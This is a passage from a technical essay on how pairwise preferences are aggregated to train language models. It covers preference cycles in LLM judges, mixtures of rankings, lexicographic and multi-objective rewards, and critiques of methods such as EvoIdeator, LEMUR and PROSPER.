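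Counting cycles also misses milder inconsistencies. Suppose a judge gives A a 90 per cent chance of beating B, and B the same chance of beating C, but gives A only a 55 per cent chance of beating C. There is no cycle, but the last figure is lower than the first two suggest. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) therefore also measures how far each win rate is from the rate implied by the other two.

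### More answers and narrower questions

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Back to Blackwell*, measured how cycles depend on the number of answers. The small model Qwen2.5-7B wrote answers to 100 prompts, and Qwen3-14B judged them. The judge saw each pair in both orders, and the researchers averaged five verdicts to reduce random variation. They counted the prompts with a cycle of any length and the prompts with no Condorcet winner.

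Cycles and missing Condorcet winners both became frequent when there were enough answers. This is partly because larger sets of answers contain many more groups of three that could form a cycle. Four answers contain four such groups, and ten contain 120. The result is also consistent with the proof that, under random preferences, cycles become almost certain as the number of answers grows. For training, a missing Condorcet winner matters more than a cycle among poor answers.

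Each prompt came with a checklist of things a good answer should do. Both problems were less common, but still occurred, when the judge compared answers on one item at a time instead of on the whole checklist at once. But these results are averages over items. If each checklist had five items, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of a cycle, about 41 per cent of prompts would have a cycle on at least one item.

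### Several orderings in one model

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, propose that a model's cycles come from several consistent rankings. They asked seven models which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should sacrifice, which of two cities had more people, and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. Each of the four sets had 50 items, and the questions covered every pair within a set, in four wordings and both orders.

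They first tested whether one score per item, plus independent random noise, could explain the choices. If so, a model that usually chose A over B and B over C should choose A over C at least as often as it made either of those choices. The models broke this condition more than chance would explain in nearly every case, even when each wording and order was analyzed separately.

Some of the violations were cycles. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. But the condition can also fail without a cycle. If a model chooses A over B 90 per cent of the time, B over C 60 per cent and A over C 70 per cent, the ranking A, B, C still matches all three majorities.

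Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture of up to five rankings, in which the model draws a ranking at random for each choice and follows it with some noise. They fitted it to four fifths of the pairs and used it to predict the choices on the rest. The mixture predicted at least as well as a single ranking in most cases, with the largest gains on the driving dilemmas and the half-lives.

Better prediction from several rankings is good evidence that a single score leaves something out, but weaker evidence that a model has several sets of values. In DeepSeek-R1 14B's rankings of cities by population, Denver came third in two rankings with a combined weight of 41 per cent, and 41st in the main ranking. A question about population has one right answer, so Chawla and colleagues describe this as structured confusion rather than a difference in values.

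Gemma 4 31B's choices in the driving dilemmas are harder for Chawla and colleagues' theory to explain. They failed the test of whether a single score could explain them, but the best mixture of rankings gave all the weight to one ranking, so something other than a mixture must have caused the failure. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish several rankings from noise correlated across comparisons. The Arena votes on near-copies show how similarity between items could produce such a failure with only one ranking.

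### Noise, mixtures and competing criteria

If noise causes a cycle, more data should remove it. *Game Arena* (2026) shows this with results from Werewolf, a game of deception that language models played against one another. Samples of 1,000 games contained about two cycles on average, while the full set of 31,472 games contained none. Researchers can apply the same test to feedback by repeating each comparison, provided they vary the order and wording to avoid repeating the same bias.

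A cycle that comes from a mixture of rankings can persist however many times the comparisons are repeated. But the percentages of choices for A over B, B over C and C over A can then add up to at most 200, a limit that Regenwetter and colleagues applied to people's choices. If a judge makes all three choices every time, the total is 300, which no mixture of rankings can explain. Below the limit, it helps to record the three choices together, because if the mixture consists of different people, each person's own answers should be transitive.

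Competing criteria can produce cycles that break the limit. A judge that compares one pair of answers on accuracy and another on tone may give the same verdict each time it sees a pair, yet still prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Tversky thought his students switched between prizes and odds in a similar way. If this is the cause, the judge should have a stable cycle overall but none when it compares the same answers on accuracy alone or tone alone. Zhang and colleagues' checklist result partly fits this explanation, but a narrower question may also be easier and so lead to fewer errors. To rule that out, they would have to repeat both kinds of comparison until random variation no longer mattered.

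Cycles are easy to find by combining criteria. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) compared language models on measures such as accuracy and running time, counting three measures at a time as votes on each pair of models. At least one cycle appeared in 51 of the 57 subject areas tested. But the search had many chances to find one, because there were 20 ways to choose three of the six measures and many sets of three models to try.

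*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) deliberately built cycles from ratings of answers. In one pattern, A beats B on honesty, B beats C on helpfulness, and C beats A on honesty. The resulting sets of 216 to 363 examples are useful for testing whether a model can learn cycles, but they do not show that anyone preferred the answers in a circle overall.

The existing measurements don't show how much each explanation contributes. Noise could account for the low rates in the table, but cycles remained common after Zhang and colleagues averaged repeated verdicts in both orders. A study could separate the explanations much better if it repeated every comparison, overall and by criterion, and kept each judge's answers together.

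### What the data leave out about the public

Annotators and Arena visitors are not a random sample of the public. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites earlier work showing that majority voting among annotators can under-represent some social groups. If a group is missing from the data altogether, no way of combining the labels can recover its preferences.

Arena votes also combine judgments from different people on different prompts. One visitor may compare poems and another computer code, so a cycle among models could arise because each model is good at different tasks. Similarly, a clear winner among models does not mean that people agree on the best answer to a particular question.

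LLM judges cannot fill these gaps by replacing human raters. The three judges that Jahan and colleagues tested agreed with the human choice only 68 or 69 per cent of the time. A weighted sum of nine features of the answers, such as coherence and completeness, did about as well. Some of the remaining error may reflect disagreement among the raters, which cannot be measured with only one label per pair.

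Chawla and colleagues also fitted their mixture to human answers to the driving dilemmas. A ranking that protected children and pregnant women had 59 per cent of the weight, one that protected doctors and executives had 26 per cent, and a third had 15 per cent. These are shares of comparisons from a crowdsourced dataset, so they do not show that 59 per cent of the public holds the first view or that each participant holds only one.

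## Training experiments with more than one reward

When people's comparisons mix several criteria, engineers can fit a separate reward to each criterion instead of one score to all of them. They then need a way to choose when the rewards conflict. Researchers have tried ranking the rewards by priority, allowing "incomparable" as an answer, giving each reward a weight or a limit, and judging each option by the criterion on which it scores worst.

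To test whether separate rewards help, an experiment should include a single reward with the same comparisons, training and test. Most experiments so far fail to match at least one of these, so part of each reported gain may have another cause.

### Learning what comes first

*Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences* (Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar, 2022) presents a method that uses someone's choices to infer what she cares about and in what order. Earlier methods for learning lexicographic preferences usually needed a list of attributes, such as price and size, and learned only their order. This method also learns the attributes, as reward functions.

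Suppose a doctor compares treatments A and B, and let d₁ be A's lead over B on the first reward. The chance that she considers A significantly better on that reward is

P(A better on 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α₁(d₁ − ε₁)))

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with two extra parameters. A larger α₁ makes her choices more consistent, and ε₁ is a tolerance for small differences. She counts A's lead as significant more than half the time only if it is larger than ε₁. The chance that she considers B significantly better comes from the same formula with −d₁ in place of d₁. In all other cases she treats the two as tied and goes on to the second reward. With two rewards,

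P(A preferred) = P(A better on 1) + P(tied on 1) × P(A better on 2)

This formula is not strictly lexicographic, despite the method's name, because it includes a tolerance. It is a noisy version of the rule followed by the employer in Tversky's example, who ignored small differences in IQ, and it can produce cycles for the same reason. Hüyük and colleagues give an example of such a cycle in which every α and ε is 1.

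| Treatment | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| X | −0.6 | 2 |
| Y | 0 | 0 |
| Z | 0.6 | −2 |

The doctor prefers X to Y with probability 0.48 and Y to X with probability 0.42. Otherwise, she finds them tied on both rewards. The probabilities are the same for Y against Z. But Z leads X by 1.2 on the first reward, which is more than the tolerance, so she prefers Z to X with probability 0.55 and X to Z with probability 0.43, completing the cycle.

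Setting the tolerance to zero doesn't fix the problem, because the chances of "better" and "worse" then add up to one and the doctor never considers the second reward. The formula becomes lexicographic only as ε shrinks to zero and α grows faster than ε shrinks.

Hüyük and colleagues tested the method on simulated chemotherapy, which shrinks a tumour but lowers the white blood cell count. The first objective was to keep the average count at five or more, and the second was to keep the tumour small. Every plan that reached five got the same first reward, so ties were common and the second objective often mattered. They fitted either two ordered rewards or a single reward to 1,000 comparisons of treatment plans.

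The ordered rewards predicted 92.4 per cent of new comparisons correctly, and the single reward predicted 89.1 per cent. The researchers then trained a treatment policy on each. Simulated experts preferred plans from the policy trained on the ordered rewards about 69 per cent of the time, though this varied by 15 points over five runs.

Both methods had the same data, but the simulated experts chose by the same formula that the ordered method fits, which gave that method an advantage. When the experts followed a single reward instead, the ordered method still did best, though by a smaller margin, so the extra reward did no harm. Neither test shows that real doctors choose by the ordered method's formula.

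The second example used real decisions about liver transplants in the United States in 2019. Hüyük and colleagues inferred a preference each time a liver went to one patient rather than another on the waiting list, which gave them about 2.45 million preferences. They described each patient by benefit, the extra days of life a transplant would bring, and by need, which depends on how long the patient would survive without one.

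The single reward counted one day of need as equal to 1.6 days of benefit, however much the patients differed. The ordered model's first reward consisted almost entirely of need and its second almost entirely of benefit. The ordered model usually favoured the needier patient once the gap in need passed about 65 days. This fits American practice, in which hospitals receive organ offers for their sickest patients first and doctors may then decline an organ to wait for a better match.

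Hüyük and colleagues conclude that no difference in benefit can outweigh a gap of more than 65 days. Their fitted model is slightly less strict, because benefit has a small weight in the first reward, so four more years of benefit would raise the limit to about 75 days. When two patients have equal first rewards, the model goes on to the second reward only 42 per cent of the time and otherwise chooses between them at random. The ordered model describes the allocations more informatively than a fixed exchange rate does, but it gives need strong rather than absolute priority.

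### An ordered checklist that isn't ordered

*EvoIdeator* (2026) applied the idea of ordered rewards to a language model that writes research proposals. An LLM judge checks each proposal against nine items. The five primary items require the proposal to build on existing work, be feasible, state a clear problem, plan for risks and have a method that can test its claim. The four secondary items cover layout, writing, innovation and length.

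*EvoIdeator* checks each proposal against five primary items and four secondary ones. If a proposal meets at least four primary items, its reward is the number of primary items it meets. Otherwise its reward is the total number of items it meets. *EvoIdeator* calls this reward lexicographic, but it can rank a proposal that meets fewer primary items above one that meets more. A proposal that meets three primary items and all four secondary ones scores 7, while one that meets all five primary items scores 5.

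The formula even violates Pareto dominance. Fixing the first proposal's two remaining faults would make it meet all nine items but lower its score from 7 to 5. A genuinely lexicographic reward would have been just as easy to write. It could give five points for each primary item and one for each secondary item, so the four secondary items together could never outweigh a primary one.

Training still improved the proposals. The researchers compared a small model, Qwen3-4B, before and after training, using 96 test questions. Each version wrote a draft and revised it after receiving the judge's criticisms. A different judge then scored the results.

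| Item | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Builds on existing work | 94% | 99% |
| Feasible | 25% | 31% |
| Clear problem | 91% | 94% |
| Plans for risks | 19% | 35% |
| Testable method | 39% | 58% |
| Writing | 92% | 99% |
| Innovation | 41% | 47% |
| Length | 33% | 18% |

These gains come from training as a whole. The main comparisons do not include the same model trained with a plain count of all nine items, so they do not measure what the ordering added.

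*EvoIdeator* attributes the poor results on length to the priority of the primary items, but this is doubtful because the trained model's first drafts met fewer than 1.5 primary items on average. For drafts that weak, the reward is the plain count, in which length matters as much as any other item.

### "Incomparable" as an answer

Training can let people report conflicts between objectives instead of settling every conflict with an order of priority. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) lets an expert who compares two options answer "better", "worse", "equal" or "incomparable". Engineers usually throw away comparisons that the expert declines to make, but Drago and colleagues treat them as information about where the objectives conflict.

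Their model gives each option a utility on every objective. Suppose there are two objectives, and the first option leads the second by δ₁ and δ₂, where a negative number means it is behind. Each answer gets a score:

- better: (δ₁ + δ₂)/2
- worse: −(δ₁ + δ₂)/2
- equal: α
- incomparable: γ × √2 × s + β

Here s is the standard deviation of δ₁ and δ₂, which is half the distance between them. The parameters α and β describe how readily the expert answers "equal" and "incomparable", and γ describes how sensitive she is to conflict. The probability of each answer is proportional to the exponential of its score.

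In the job-seeker's choice, jobs A and B scored (3, 1) and (1, 3), so A's leads are (2, −2). Let γ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0. The leads cancel, so "better" and "worse" both score 0. The standard deviation of the leads is 2, so "incomparable" scores 2.83. The exponentials of the four scores are 1, 1, 1.65 and 16.92, which add up to 20.57, so the probability of "incomparable" is 16.92/20.57, or 82 per cent. The table also gives the probabilities for other leads.

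| Leads | Better | Worse | Equal | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, −2), job A against B | 5% | 5% | 8% | 82% |
| (2.1, −1.9), job A+ against B | 5% | 4% | 8% | 82% |
| (0, 0) | 22% | 22% | 35% | 22% |
| (2, 2) | 73% | 1% | 16% | 10% |
| (4, 0.5) | 41% | 0.5% | 7% | 51% |

In the second row, the small improvement to A leaves the job-seeker as undecided as before, which the Bradley-Terry model could not predict.

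In the last row, the first option is better on both objectives, yet "incomparable" is the most likely answer, because its probability depends on how far apart the leads are and not on whether they have opposite signs. With two objectives, keeping γ below about 0.71 prevents this mistake. Drago and colleagues show that a suitable γ also exists for three objectives, but with four or more, no γ both prevents the mistake and makes "incomparable" the most likely answer to every extreme conflict.

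Fitting any model of this kind is harder than fitting a single score. The Bradley-Terry penalty is a convex function of the difference in scores, which means its graph curves upwards like a bowl. With a linear reward, a fitting procedure that keeps reducing the penalty therefore can't get stuck at a point that is only the lowest nearby. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more objectives, no model with the four labels can have a convex penalty for every label if it meets some basic requirements. These are that "better" must be the most likely label when one option is far ahead on everything, "worse" when it is far behind on everything, "equal" when there is no difference, and "incomparable" when each option is far ahead on something.

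The case of two objectives has a short proof. Consider only leads of the form (t, −t), where one objective gains exactly what the other loses, and suppose all four penalties are convex. A convex curve that levels off in both directions must be flat. So if an answer's probability approaches a positive number at both extremes of t, that probability must be the same for every t.

1. "Incomparable" is the most likely answer at both extremes, so its probability is positive there and must be a constant, c.
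2. At t = 0, "equal" is more likely than "incomparable", so c is less than one half. At the extremes "equal" is less likely than c. Its penalty therefore rises in both directions, and a convex curve that does this rises without limit, so the probability of "equal" falls to zero.
3. At the extremes, "better" and "worse" then share the remaining 1 − c. Each must be less than c, so each must also be more than 1 − 2c, which is positive. Both are therefore constant too.
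4. The four probabilities add up to one, so "equal" would also have to be constant. But its probability falls to zero, which is a contradiction.

In practice, a fitting procedure may stop at a solution that is not the best one. Drago and colleagues prove a guarantee for such solutions, but it includes an error term that grows with the share of "incomparable" answers and doesn't shrink with more data. They also give a procedure that finds the best fit for two objectives by solving a finite number of convex problems, but leave the case of three objectives open.

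The labels also don't fully determine the objectives. The model depends only on the sum of the leads and how spread out they are. With three objectives, leads of (2, −1, −1) and (1.73, −1.73, 0) have the same sum and almost the same spread, so they produce nearly the same answers. With two objectives, the labels identify the utilities except for which objective is which and how large the conflicts are relative to γ. With three or more, infinitely many sets of objectives fit the labels equally well.

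Drago and colleagues present theorems and an illustration in a small grid world, but they do not compare training under their model with training on a single reward. Their model can represent something that a single score cannot. Whether this leads to better behaviour is still unknown.

### Weights and limits

A simpler way to keep objectives apart is to ask annotators about each one separately. In 2024 Josef Dai and colleagues presented Safe RLHF, a method for training chatbots to be helpful and harmless. Annotators compare answers once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and engineers fit a separate model to each set of comparisons. The engineers then train the chatbot to be as helpful as possible while keeping its average harm below a limit.

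To keep average harm within a limit, the training procedure maximises helpfulness minus λ times harm. It raises λ while harm is above the limit and lowers λ when harm is below it. At any moment the chatbot is therefore being trained to maximise a weighted sum, but the engineers choose a limit instead of a weight, and a limit may be easier to explain and defend. However, a chatbot can stay within a limit on average harm and still occasionally give a very harmful answer, if its other answers are safe.

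In *LEMUR*, Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026) kept separate the preferences of different people, whom they call teachers. They used four simulated tasks: landing a spacecraft, hopping, running, and closing a drawer with a robot arm. In most experiments the teachers were computer programs that compared short clips of the robot's behaviour. In the running task, one teacher gave 60 per cent of the weight to one component of the true reward and 40 per cent to the other, so it favoured speed. The second reversed the weights, so it favoured saving energy.

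The LEMUR method fits one reward model to each teacher's comparisons. It then trains six agents, each of which maximises a different weighted sum of the learned rewards. The agents learn from a shared store of experience, and the method recalculates all the stored rewards whenever the reward models improve. Each user can then pick the agent that suits her.

Adikari and colleagues compared LEMUR with two agents that each followed a single reward. One used a reward model trained on all the comparisons pooled together, and the other used the average of the rewards learned from the two teachers. Both made almost no progress on any task, while LEMUR came closest to the results of agents trained on the true rewards.

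This comparison favours LEMUR, because the researchers scored it for each teacher by whichever of its six agents did best for that teacher. A method with only one agent has to satisfy every teacher with the same agent. Suppose one LEMUR agent earns 10 points for the first teacher and none for the second, and another does the reverse. LEMUR then scores 10 for both teachers, although no single agent earns 10 for both.

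The single-reward agents hardly learned at all. Scoring may not explain this, and using one number as the reward probably doesn't either. In the running task, the average of the two teachers' preferences is an ordinary reward that weights the two components equally. LEMUR succeeded even though its middle agents maximise weighted sums very close to that average. The difference may come from how the agents learn. When Adikari and colleagues tested parts of the method on the running task, removing the shared store of experience reduced performance the most.

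PbMORL is a fairer baseline. This earlier method also trained six agents, but it pooled the teachers' comparisons in one model with several outputs. The table gives the hypervolume, which measures how much of the space of possible results at least one agent matches or beats. Higher values are better, and the figures after ± are standard deviations over repeated runs.

| Task | LEMUR | PbMORL |
|---|---|---|
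| Spacecraft (thousands) | 11.0 ± 0.3 | 10.9 ± 0.6 |
| Hopping (millions) | 3.67 ± 0.28 | 2.27 ± 0.03 |
| Running (millions) | 48.6 ± 1.3 | 49.0 ± 1.2 |
| Drawer (millions) | 2.40 ± 0.97 | 3.03 ± 2.25 |

LEMUR, which keeps the teachers apart, was clearly better at hopping. On the other three tasks, the differences were well within the variation between runs. LEMUR's six agents were also spread more evenly over the possible trade-offs, most clearly at hopping.

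LEMUR still did over 90 per cent as well as agents trained on the true rewards when the teachers disagreed more sharply, with each running teacher putting 90 per cent of the weight on its favourite component. In a small test with human teachers, two people each made 200 comparisons in under half an hour, one favouring speed and the other calm movement. LEMUR learned a gait that balanced the two. But the teachers were the researchers themselves, so the test shows only that the method can work with human answers.

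### Judging by the worst criterion

LEMUR works only if a score can represent each teacher's preferences. Zhang and colleagues found that judges chose in cycles even on single checklist items, so they wanted a method without this requirement. Their algorithm, PROSPER, trains a chatbot to compare well with other chatbots on every criterion, including its weakest.

The method is based on the Blackwell winner, which extends the maximal lottery to several criteria. Each mix of answers a chatbot might give has a lowest win rate across all opponents and criteria, and the Blackwell winner is the mix for which that rate is highest. It is named after the mathematician David Blackwell, who showed in 1956 that von Neumann's minimax theorem fails when there are several payoffs instead of one.

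With one criterion, the theorem guarantees that a chatbot that commits to a mix of answers first can secure the same win rate as one that sees its opponent's mix before choosing its own. Methods that train a chatbot by playing it against itself, such as some versions of Nash learning, depend on this.

To see why it fails with two criteria, suppose a chatbot can give only two answers, one accurate but blunt and the other friendly but vague. The blunt answer always wins on accuracy, and the friendly one always wins on tone. Identical answers each win half the time. We judge the chatbot by the lower of its two win rates.

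If the chatbot commits first, its best strategy is to give each answer half the time, which guarantees a win rate of only 1/4 on each criterion. For example, if the opponent always gives the blunt answer, the chatbot loses on accuracy whenever it is friendly and wins half the time when it is blunt. If the opponent commits first, the chatbot can copy the opponent's mix of answers, which guarantees a win rate of 1/2 on both criteria.

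The theorem assumes that an opponent who mixes two replies does at least as well as the average of the two. When the chatbot plays the even mix, an opponent who is always blunt holds its win rate to 1/4 on accuracy, and one who is always friendly holds it to 1/4 on tone. If the opponent instead chooses between the two replies with equal probability, the chatbot's win rate rises to 1/2 on both criteria. The opponent loses its advantage by mixing because each reply is strong on a different criterion.

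Zhang and colleagues get round the problem by fixing the order. The chatbot commits first, and the opponent then looks for its weakest point. Normally this would mean training a second chatbot as the opponent and retraining it every time the first one changed. They avoid this by penalising the opponent for departing from the original model, which lets them calculate the best opponent with a formula. It gives each answer a probability proportional to

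(original probability) × exp(−w/β)

where w is the chatbot's win rate against that answer on the chosen criterion, and a smaller β allows a fiercer opponent. Suppose the original model gives two answers equally often, and the chatbot beats one of them 90 per cent of the time and the other 30 per cent. The opponent gives the tougher answer 65 per cent of the time if β is 1 and 95 per cent if β is 0.2.

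The opponent may also choose how to weight the criteria, but it can always do at least as well by putting all the weight on one criterion as by spreading it. PROSPER therefore checks the items on a prompt's checklist one at a time and finds the one on which the chatbot does worst. It estimates everything from sampled answers, then adjusts the chatbot to do better on that item. The opponent is only a calculation, so there is just one model to train.

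The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B, the model that wrote the answers for the cycle measurements. The main comparison method, reinforcement learning from checklist feedback (RLCF), scores each answer on every item and adds up the scores with weights that another language model chooses. Zhang and colleagues also tested two reduced versions of PROSPER, one that asked the judge for a single overall verdict on the checklist and one that always used the original model as the opponent. These are the results on two standard chatbot tests, where higher scores are better. The adjusted versions correct for style or length.

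| Training | Arena-Hard | Arena-Hard, adjusted | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4 | 44.2 | 37.1 | 25.3 |
| RLCF | 42.5 | 43.9 | 41.4 | 17.2 |
| PROSPER, overall verdict | 44.2 | 42.0 | 55.3 | 38.2 |
| PROSPER, original model as opponent | 47.6 | 45.5 | 51.2 | 33.6 |
| PROSPER, full | 49.2 | 46.1 | 55.4 | 37.6 |

PROSPER beats RLCF on every measure, but the two methods differ in more than how they combine criteria. RLCF's judge scores each answer on its own, while PROSPER's compares answers in pairs. The version of PROSPER with an overall verdict is a better baseline for measuring the value of separate criteria, because it also uses paired comparisons and a calculated opponent. The full method scores 5 points higher than that version on Arena-Hard and 4 points higher on the adjusted score, but no higher on AlpacaEval. Almost all of PROSPER's 14-point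 lead over RLCF on AlpacaEval must therefore come from something other than separate criteria.

Even the gain on Arena-Hard may partly come from extra information, since the full method gets a verdict on every checklist item and the reduced one gets a single verdict. The method had little effect on knowledge and reasoning, with an average of 71.7 on five other tests, compared with 72.6 for the original model.

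Judging by the worst criterion also has a drawback that these tests may not reveal. If a chatbot wins 40 per cent of comparisons on formatting and 45 per cent on accuracy, PROSPER trains it to improve its formatting, although most users would probably care more about accuracy. Like the maximin rule for choosing flats, PROSPER assumes that levels on different criteria are comparable.

### A rule that people can see

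With each of these methods, someone still has to decide what happens when objectives conflict. The first method ranks the objectives, LEMUR weights them, and PROSPER looks at the worst case. Training also usually maximises a single number. For each of LEMUR's agents this is a weighted sum, and for PROSPER it is a value that summarises the chatbot's weakest point. Drago and colleagues similarly criticise methods that collect feedback on each objective separately, saying that these effectively reduce to problems with one objective. Their own model leaves conflicts unresolved until somebody has to choose one policy to use.

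Defenders of separate rewards can reply that people can at least see the rule and change it. A hospital that learns its allocations put need first beyond a gap of 65 days can debate whether 65 is the right number. A LEMUR user who changes her mind can switch to another agent without making new comparisons. A standard reward model also contains a rule, roughly the Borda count, but few engineers chose it, and identifying it took a proof. The fault in *EvoIdeator*'s reward is visible in a two-line formula, and anyone who notices it can correct it.

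This is a good reason to keep objectives apart even where the measured gains are small. It is a weaker reason when the learned rewards don't match their labels. Someone who adjusts the weight on "safety" will be misled if that reward also measures something else, and with three or more objectives the four-label comparisons can't rule this out. People may also disagree about the rule once they see it. If Ann wants the fast robot and Ben wants the one that saves energy, they can see their options clearly with six agents to choose from, but they still have to agree on one.
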